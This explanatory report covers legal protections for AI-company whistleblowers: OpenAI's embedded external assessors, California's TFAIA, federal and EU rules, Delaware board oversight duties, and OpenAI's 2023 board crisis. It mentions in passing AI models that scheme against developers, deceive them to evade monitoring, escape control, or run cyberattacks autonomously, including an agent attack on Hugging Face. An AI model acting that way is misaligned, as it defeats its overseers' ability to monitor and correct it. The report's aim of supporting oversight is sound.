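METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, where Balesni was a founding member, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

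The assessors have much narrower access than an employee does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seemed able to talk to employees.

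Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI will approve in advance which employees they may speak to. If someone else approaches them, the six must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that give Apollo some protection. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

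OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Requiring confirmation can keep a mistaken remark out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether an employee's warning gets published.

The approved list partly meets the request for clearer rules, because employees on it know that OpenAI allows them to contact Apollo. OpenAI does not appear to have published a general rule for everyone else. An engineer who isn't on the list and thinks a safety test was inadequate can still use the company's anonymous Integrity Line, but can't discuss the problem in any depth with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

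## What the law requires of a company that receives a report

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) has required the largest developers to respond to reports that staff make inside the company. An OpenAI engineer who can't speak freely to Apollo can also go to the state's attorney general, and the act protects some employees who do this, even if the danger they report breaks no law.

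### Why older laws leave a gap

The United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Private employees are covered by separate laws, most of them tied to a particular kind of wrongdoing. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the law Devin Kim is using against xAI, applies in every industry but covers only suspected violations of law.

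Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected the employee. The TFAIA might have, since it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, but the employee would have needed reason to fear far more damage than the hacking of one company.

An employee who discovers securities fraud has more protection, but may lose some of it by reporting only to the company. Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty Trust, a real estate company, that his supervisor had removed certain internal controls in violation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud. The company fired him shortly afterwards, in 2014, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Clarifies Whistleblower Under Dodd-Frank*. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010,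 which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. But the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, the financial regulator, which Somers had not done.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg acknowledged that the court's reading of the statute "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation than the alternative", according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018), but the court thought the text was unambiguous.

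Sarbanes-Oxley still protects employees who report internally if they file a complaint with the Department of Labor in time, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*. But the law applies only to publicly traded companies and certain subsidiaries, and it covers only listed kinds of misconduct, such as fraud, according to the National Law Review.

Robert Gruendel warned executives at Figure AI about what the company had told investors, but neither law might protect him. Dodd-Frank would not unless he also told the SEC, and Sarbanes-Oxley may not because Figure's shares aren't publicly traded. The ruling gives a well-advised employee a reason to contact the SEC before the company, or at the same time, though AI companies generally want employees to come to them first.

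### Which companies and dangers the TFAIA covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became the TFAIA, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer has to set up a reporting channel only if it is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

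In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. SpaceX has since bought xAI, and its affiliates' revenue should now make xAI a large developer too. The analysis did not list Anthropic, although Anthropic has written a framework for complying with the law.

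An employee can report a lawful activity only if it creates a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, with a material contribution from the developer's model. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

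- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

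This leaves out many serious dangers. If a chatbot encouraged a hundred users to kill themselves in separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify, because a person carried it out and eight deaths are too few. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical model that would carry out cyberattacks for a user who bypassed its safeguards. It would not qualify either, because a human directs the attack and the expected damage is only in the tens of millions of dollars.

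But the hypothetical company also lied about its test results, and the TFAIA can apply to that because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who sees a large developer skip a test that its framework requires can now report a violation of California law without estimating how many people might die.

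This will probably help more employees than the catastrophic risk clause. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### Who may report, and to whom

The TFAIA's own protections apply to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, the theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, and a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

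LawAI thinks this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct. Section 1102.5 still protects employees outside the definition when they report violations of the TFAIA, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, even when the danger is imminent.

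Under California's AI safety law, a covered employee may report a present danger from a foreseeable risk. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has happened. This seems to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but they help define which employees are covered.

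The article's other criticism is stronger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to know that a particular fault would cause enough damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it would, not proof, but this might not be very reassuring to an engineer deciding whether to risk a job.

### What the company must do with a report

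A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, it must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but it must still share it with the others.

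These requirements should prevent the silence that Shane Jones describes at Microsoft. They don't set a deadline for finishing an investigation, and a company can release the product while it is still sending monthly updates. OpenAI does not commit to the monthly or quarterly updates in its published policy, as AIWI noticed.

An employee who believes in good faith that the danger is real can use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. An engineer who honestly misreads a test result might therefore use the channel properly but have no claim under the TFAIA if the company identifies and fires them. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

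Frontier developers of any size must tell covered employees about their rights and may not use a contract or policy to prevent them from making protected reports. The consent requirement that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using in 2024 would be illegal if it stopped a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to a federal agency.

### What the employee can win

An employee who sues for retaliation under the TFAIA has the same burden of proof as Kim does under section 1102.5, and the company has the same burden as Kim's employer. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable attorney's fees.

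The employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. In deciding, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. A temporary order could matter a great deal to someone whose visa or unvested equity depends on the job, since winning three years later may be too late.

The government's penalties for retaliation are a much weaker threat than the damages and legal costs of a lawsuit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its safety framework or fails to report an incident, but this penalty doesn't cover retaliation. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

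### The first eleven months

Nobody outside the government knows how many people have made reports under the law. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general's annual summaries don't begin until January 2027. No retaliation lawsuit under the TFAIA seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI called for a stronger TFAIA, under which developers would monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and improve their cybersecurity. Neither proposal would protect more employees.

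On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied mainly on laws older and broader than the TFAIA. He alleged that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it would keep working constructively with his office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

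*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Bonta also asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office. He particularly needs insiders because, he says, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Section 1102.5 protects any OpenAI employee under California law who takes him evidence of a suspected violation, even if that person is not a covered employee and does not predict a catastrophe.

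### Four people under the TFAIA

The table applies the law to three people from earlier cases and to an imaginary contractor. Jones and Kim made their reports before the law took effect, but it was in force when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak.

| | Does the person qualify? | Does the subject qualify? | Does the receiver qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Probably not | No | His managers and the FTC would; OpenAI's board and LinkedIn readers would not |
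| Devin Kim, xAI | Yes after he joined the safety team; arguable before | Biological weapons, possibly; racial bias, no | Jimmy Ba and Elon Musk would |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI | Almost certainly | Possibly | His superiors would; METR would not |
| A contractor who labels data | No | Possibly | A manager or the attorney general would, if the person qualified |

Jones tested image generators in his spare time, so he probably wasn't responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Microsoft was not among the frontier developers that LawAI could identify. California's Labor Code wouldn't help an employee whose contract is under another state's law, and Jones had turned to Washington State's officials. Even if he had worked for a covered company in San Francisco, violent and sexualised images are not among the three kinds of catastrophe listed in the law.

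**Kim** has a better case, but only for some of his warnings. He told Ba that Grok might help people make biological weapons. That is one of the listed dangers if the help is expert-level and not already available elsewhere, but help making an ordinary bomb is not listed. He gave the first of these warnings in early 2025, when he led research tools, so he would have to argue that building evaluation software made him responsible for catastrophic risks. He was on the safety team full time when he wrote his August report, but that report was about discrimination, so his best-documented complaint would still depend on section 1102.5.

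Korbak worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so he should count as a covered employee. He says OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. After the attack, he had stronger grounds than most people to fear a model acting outside human control, but he would still need reasonable cause to expect harm on the required scale. He could avoid that requirement if he reported a breach of OpenAI's safety framework or a failure to disclose an incident.

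His conversations with METR complicate his claim to protection. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI told staff that the three researchers had shared confidential information with "a third-party AI safety organization", and the TFAIA does not protect reports to such an organisation. He would keep the protection for his warnings to his superiors. If those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him just for sharing the information.

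Suppose a contractor is rating a model's answers and sees accurate, unpublished instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. The legislature may have had this kind of danger in mind, but the TFAIA and section 1102.5 protect only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. They would still have to show that labelling data made them responsible for handling catastrophic risks.

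### The trade secret objection

Earlier drafts of the bill covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the coverage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had warned about the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. He thought that if the law protected too many people, many more might use it unfairly against their companies. His group wanted to protect the public without exposing trade secrets or letting whistleblowers drag companies into disputes.

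Excluding contractors is a poor way to protect secrets, though the worry about secrets is reasonable. The TFAIA protects reports only if they go to the company or to government, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to another agency. Adding contractors would let more people report to the company or government without permitting any of them to tell a competitor or a newspaper.

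xAI made a stronger version of the argument against a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data publicly. It called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Competitors can read a public disclosure, whereas they should never see a confidential report to the attorney general.

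Protecting more people would also lead to more mistaken reports, each of which could take up the company's time, and a government office could leak a secret. But aviation, car and rail companies also have secrets, and the Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws in those industries protect contractors who report safety hazards. AI companies would need to explain why their contractors are a greater risk.

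### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It regulates developers of the most powerful models, but leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing employment law. That law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It does not require 50 victims, and LawAI notes that it can cover significant harm to one person. It also protects contractors, so the data labeller would have a much better claim in New York.

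The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of EU law. Under the AI Act, this protection was due to cover breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. The EU also launched a secure tool for reporting AI concerns in late 2025, according to Transformer. The Directive does not cover reports of dangers that break no rule, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee in Dublin could therefore report inadequate safeguards as a breach of law, while a colleague in San Francisco might only be able to raise them as a disagreement with management.

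The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would come closer to New York's standard. It would cover a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of chatbots that make users emotionally dependent and contribute to psychotic episodes, which the bill would cover but the TFAIA probably would not.

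Under the bill, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration under agreements signed in advance, so a case like Kim's could stay in open court. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists independent contractors among those the bill would protect, although Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them.

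Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, because Congress almost always passes that bill. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the original by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November. Unless Congress passes one version before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the proposal again.

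## What reaches the board and what directors must do with it

Company law deals with what directors do about an employee's warning, while whistleblower laws mostly cover how the company treats the employee. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and since 1996 Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems and respond to them. Lawyers often call this the Caremark duty of oversight, after the health care company in the first case.

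Directors owe the duty to the company and its stockholders. Stockholders enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, and any damages the directors pay go to the company. An engineer who loses a job after writing to the board can't use the duty to get it back, but the duty gives directors a personal reason to read the letter. Many Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this protection doesn't extend to a director who consciously disregards the need for oversight. Weinstein, Richter and Ranga's *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* adds that insurance may not cover such a director either.

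### Two ways to breach the duty

The judge in the 1996 case, William Allen, called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, as Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, recalls. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court described two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

- They set up no system for bringing them information about serious risks.
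- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was about the first kind of breach. Contaminated ice cream had killed three people. Food safety was the manufacturer's most important compliance issue, yet its board received no regular reports on it, according to Skadden (2021). The Supreme Court let the case proceed. When a risk is critical to the business, directors can't let managers decide what the board hears.

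Boeing's stockholders alleged both kinds after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They said the board had not regularly discussed airplane safety and had no procedure for getting safety updates from managers. The Delaware Court of Chancery found in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig* (2021) that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the directors had no reporting system and had ignored a warning. The directors settled. The company received $237.5 million and created a board committee for aerospace safety.

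In 2023 the same court extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. McDonald's stockholders had accused its former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers' duties generally cover their own area, while a chief executive's covers the whole company, according to ACC Docket. The extension matters for safety reports because directors depend on officers to pass information up. McDonald's directors got the claims against them dismissed because they had responded to the problem. Even a "grossly negligent" response would not have shown bad faith, according to BCLP's *Recent Delaware Cases Clarify Caremark Oversight Duties for Directors and Executive Officers*.

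As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A court would probably accept that model safety is as central to OpenAI's business as food safety is to an ice cream company's. It is harder to predict which warnings about a model would oblige the directors to act.

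### Why stockholders seldom win

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so stockholders normally have to ask the board to bring it. They can skip this step if they show that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability and so can't judge the claim impartially. Stockholders need detailed facts to show this before they can question any witnesses, and they usually get those facts from board records. According to Weinstein and colleagues, recent changes to Delaware law have narrowed stockholders' access to those records. In July 2025, Meta's stockholders went to trial seeking $8 billion, in what was perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim against a public company's directors, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

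A second Boeing case shows how much directors can know without being liable. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Zurn (2026) dismissed the stockholders' suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The stockholders had spent 95 pages listing safety updates that the board received over three years, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn, the judge in both Boeing cases, agreed with the directors' lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and thought the stockholders' argument would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

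By her account, a red flag must be such a clear sign of lawbreaking or a coming corporate disaster that ignoring it implies the directors consciously disregarded their duty. They must actually have seen it, and it must concern a problem similar to the one that caused the harm.

Many of Boeing's updates failed this test because they described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce and defective parts from a supplier. Delaware judges treat such risks differently from violations of law. Directors may not knowingly break the law, but they must decide which lawful risks are worth taking. After a disaster, almost any lawful risk looks like a mistake, and a judge is badly placed to say what the right decision would have been. Directors who feared being sued over every bad outcome might also avoid risks that stockholders wanted them to take.

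This reasoning is persuasive for stockholders, who chose to invest in a risky company, but much less so for people harmed by a model, who made no such choice. The oversight duty, however, exists to protect the company, and many AI safety reports concern decisions that are dangerous but lawful. A board that hears such a report and approves the launch anyway has usually made a business decision. One exception is a large developer's breach of its own published safety framework, which directors can't treat purely as a business risk now that the TFAIA is in force.

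### When a letter counts as a warning

The closest precedent for an engineer's letter is a draft legal complaint that the board of Regions Financial, a bank, received in November 2019. In it, Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel, explained in detail why its overdraft fees were illegal and said the bank had fired him for raising the issue. Regions settled with Lee within two weeks but kept charging the fees until July 2021. It later paid $191 million in a settlement with the federal consumer finance regulator.

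Delaware judges have often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, because an accusation doesn't show that anyone did wrong. In September 2025, however, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that a complaint from Lee, a former bank employee, could be one. There were reasons to doubt Lee, who was disgruntled and mainly complained that the bank had passed him over for promotion because he was a man. But his job had included identifying legal risks, and his account was specific. Ducayet and Armbruster report in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* that letters from legislators and enforcement actions against other banks were not red flags on their own.

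McCormick was deciding only whether the case could go forward, so the directors may still win. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal.

Suppose a red-teamer at a large AI developer writes to the board two weeks before a launch. If the letter says only that the model is too dangerous to release, the warning concerns a lawful risk, and a court would probably defer to the directors' decision. The letter would be much closer to Lee's if it named a biological weapons test that the company's published framework requires, included records showing that the team had skipped it, and identified the executive who knew. The red-teamer's job would also strengthen the letter, although McCormick stressed Lee's experience with legal risk and a red-teamer's expertise is technical. Shane Jones's letter to Microsoft's board would be a harder case, because most of the pictures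 he described broke no obvious law and Microsoft is a Washington State corporation.

A board that wanted to show it had acted on the second letter could:

1. give the original letter, not a summary, to a named committee
2. have someone outside the launch team check whether the test took place
3. decide whether the launch should wait for the answer
4. read the findings and set a date for fixing any violation
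5. record in its minutes what it learned, what it decided and why.

Stockholders and judges will reconstruct the board's thinking from its records. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks and to record how they handle those risks as they do so. Regions' directors had hired a law firm to investigate, but the bank blacked out so much of the minutes that the court could not tell what the firm had found or recommended.

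### Whether the board can send it back to management

Directors can't investigate everything themselves, and the law often lets them pass a letter to management. Boeing's board knew that workers were sometimes certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2022, managers told directors about new training and an analysis of the causes, and in 2023 they reported that these efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." Zurn still saw no red flag requiring the board to act, because management was working on the problem and reporting back.

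This standard is generous to directors. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read the ruling as a return to a narrower view of liability than McCormick took in the Regions case. They also distinguish Boeing's board from that of Regions, whose directors had allegedly let illegal fees continue while the bank looked for other revenue to replace them. An AI company's board would be in a similar position to Regions' if it learned that a model on sale had missed a legally required test and kept selling it until the next model was ready.

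Sending the letter back to management is hardest to defend when the letter accuses the managers who would receive it, or when the directors never ask what happened next. In a 2025 case involving Teligent, the Court of Chancery rejected a system in which management decided whether and when to tell the board about compliance problems, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. A board can ask management to fix a problem without letting management decide whether the board hears about it again.

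### How reports shrink on the way up

Most safety reports never become letters to the board. At OpenAI, a safety concern can stop with a manager, Compliance or senior leaders before it reaches the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), often for good reason.

Many serious reports can fail to reach the board even when everyone handling them is conscientious. If a report has to pass through four people, and each of them recognises and forwards 70 percent of serious reports, only about 24 percent will reach the directors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The directors have no way to tell how many are missing.

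A report can also reach the board in a milder form. Boeing's safety committee read that "stamping allegations" were a moderate risk with corrective action plans under way. That may have been a fair summary, but an employee's claim that colleagues are signing off work they haven't done is more alarming than "moderate risk" suggests.

Boeing gave its directors some unfiltered detail. They received figures from Speak Up, its channel for employees' safety concerns, and the safety committee heard about one report of possibly incorrect fasteners on a wing. The stockholders also described whistleblowers who said Boeing had retaliated against them, but Zurn set those accounts aside because the stockholders had not alleged that the board knew about them.

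Directors may therefore be legally safer if a particular warning never reaches them. But a board that arranges to hear nothing has no reporting system, which is the first kind of breach. Under the second Boeing ruling, asking for more reports also doesn't automatically make directors liable. It is harder to hold a company responsible when it has a respectable system that happens to miss the worst reports.

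OpenAI's Hugging Face breach could raise this problem. Two employees reportedly warned executives beforehand, but it isn't publicly known whether the directors heard about the warnings. If they didn't, stockholders would have trouble arguing that the board ignored a warning. They would have to show that the board had no real reporting system, or sue the executives under the duty that the McDonald's case established.

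### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and he returned five days later. The board controlled a nonprofit, so it had no stockholders who could sue the directors for poor oversight. Its members have since said it was hard to oversee the company when they doubted what Altman told them.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that Sam Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, she said, so it took the directors years to conclude that they couldn't believe him.

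Other witnesses supported parts of this account in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Former director Tasha McCauley said in a video deposition that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

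Much of what the directors knew came from executives who went around Altman. Toner testified that the decision to remove him began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

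Mira Murati testified that Altman, citing OpenAI's lawyers, told her a new model could skip the joint safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. But Murati had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

Altman disputed the witnesses' portrayal of him. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and replied "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

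OpenAI had also commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The firm concluded that Altman was removed because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had removed him without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

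The review's account partly matches that of the former directors, since Toner also denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the decision. A loss of trust can still be a safety problem, because a board can't judge whether a launch is safe if it can't rely on the chief executive's account of it. The published summary doesn't say whether Altman had misled the directors, which is the main point in dispute.

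The trial didn't settle it either. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on May 18 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

One of Musk's paid experts, the law professor David Schizer, testified about what a nonprofit's board should do if a chief executive released a model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none. He said the board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed that Musk's version of events was true, but the principle is sound, because after one false statement, even a harmless one, directors can't rely on what the chief executive tells them next.

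The directors' own process was weak too. They had reason to seek information from sources other than Altman, but they removed him before completing an inquiry that might have persuaded employees, including Murati. An independent investigation begun when Sutskever first came forward could have produced documents to show the staff, or given Altman a chance to correct mistakes.

### What each board can see and stop

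OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman as a member, according to Fortune (2024), so the committee included the executive whose decisions it would oversee. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent committee of four people, without Altman, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

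When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said the five trustees would have no financial interest in the company and would elect a majority of its directors within four years. A large enough majority of the other stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The table compares these bodies with the Microsoft committee that Jones wrote to.

| Body | What it receives | Who selects the information | What it can stop |
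|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Briefings on major releases, monitoring results and some staff concerns | Company leaders brief it; Compliance may escalate concerns | It can delay a release |
| OpenAI's Audit Committee | Some serious misconduct allegations | Staff who handle the investigation | OpenAI's reporting policy gives it no stated power over releases |
| Anthropic's board | Quarterly updates on reports of RSP violations, and prompt notice of substantiated material risks | The Responsible Scaling Officer handles reports by default | It can overrule executives and reject changes to the RSP |
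| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consultation on RSP changes and notice of certain major corporate actions | Anthropic's board and executives | It can replace the directors it elects, but has no announced veto over a launch |
| Microsoft's environmental, social and public policy committee | Jones's letter, which he sent directly | Jones, in that case | Its power over a product is unclear from the public record of his case |

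OpenAI's SSC has the clearest power over a launch, but it gets most of its information about launches from people who want them to go ahead. It also has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, which could help if members of those teams can speak without an executive in the room. The quarterly updates to directors under the TFAIA should also help.

Anthropic's trust works more slowly. The trustees could replace directors who kept ignoring safety reports about a model, but by then the model would probably have been on sale for months. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against stockholders' profits. They could delay a profitable launch for safety reasons, but members of the public can't sue them if they don't.

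### Questions a director could ask

Directors can find out whether warnings are reaching the board without understanding a model's architecture. They should first ask how many safety reports arrived in the last quarter and by which routes. A low number is ambiguous. Boeing's safety committee learned that Speak Up reports had fallen in 2023, which could mean that employees had fewer concerns or that they had stopped trusting the channel. An anonymous staff survey would help show which was true. The count should also include concerns that employees raised with managers, or the board will see only those that employees felt strongly enough about to report formally.

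Directors could also ask how many reports the company redirected and whether anyone checked what happened to them. If management tells the board that it resolved all 40 of a quarter's reports, that total might include 25 that staff sent to another team or company and closed the same day, as Microsoft's security team did with Jones's report. A director could ask for the current status of each of the 25 and the name of the person now responsible for it.

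The director should also ask who closed the remaining 15. If the executive who approved a launch also closed the complaint about it, someone else should review it. Someone outside management should pick a few closed reports at random for the director to read in the employees' own words. This would show whether the summaries had softened them and would catch reports that nobody thought serious enough to escalate.

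Finally, the board could ask how many of the people who made reports still work at the company a year later, and how their pay, performance ratings and promotions compare with those of similar colleagues. The numbers will be small, so one departure proves little, but a director can ask to see the file on it. A year is a better interval than the 30 to 45 days after which OpenAI may check for retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he took his security memo to OpenAI's directors in 2023, and the company didn't fire him until the following spring.

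## What studies of many reports show

The leading AI companies don't publish how many safety reports they receive or what becomes of them, though their directors can ask. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, calls publishing such figures "Level 2 transparency", according to Transformer. For now, researchers have to rely on press coverage, court decisions, surveys, and records from a company that runs hotlines, all of which miss many reports.

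### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, 6 with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It worked from public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but did not contact the companies.

| Person and company | Route in AIWI's entry | Effect that AIWI lists |
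|---|---|---|
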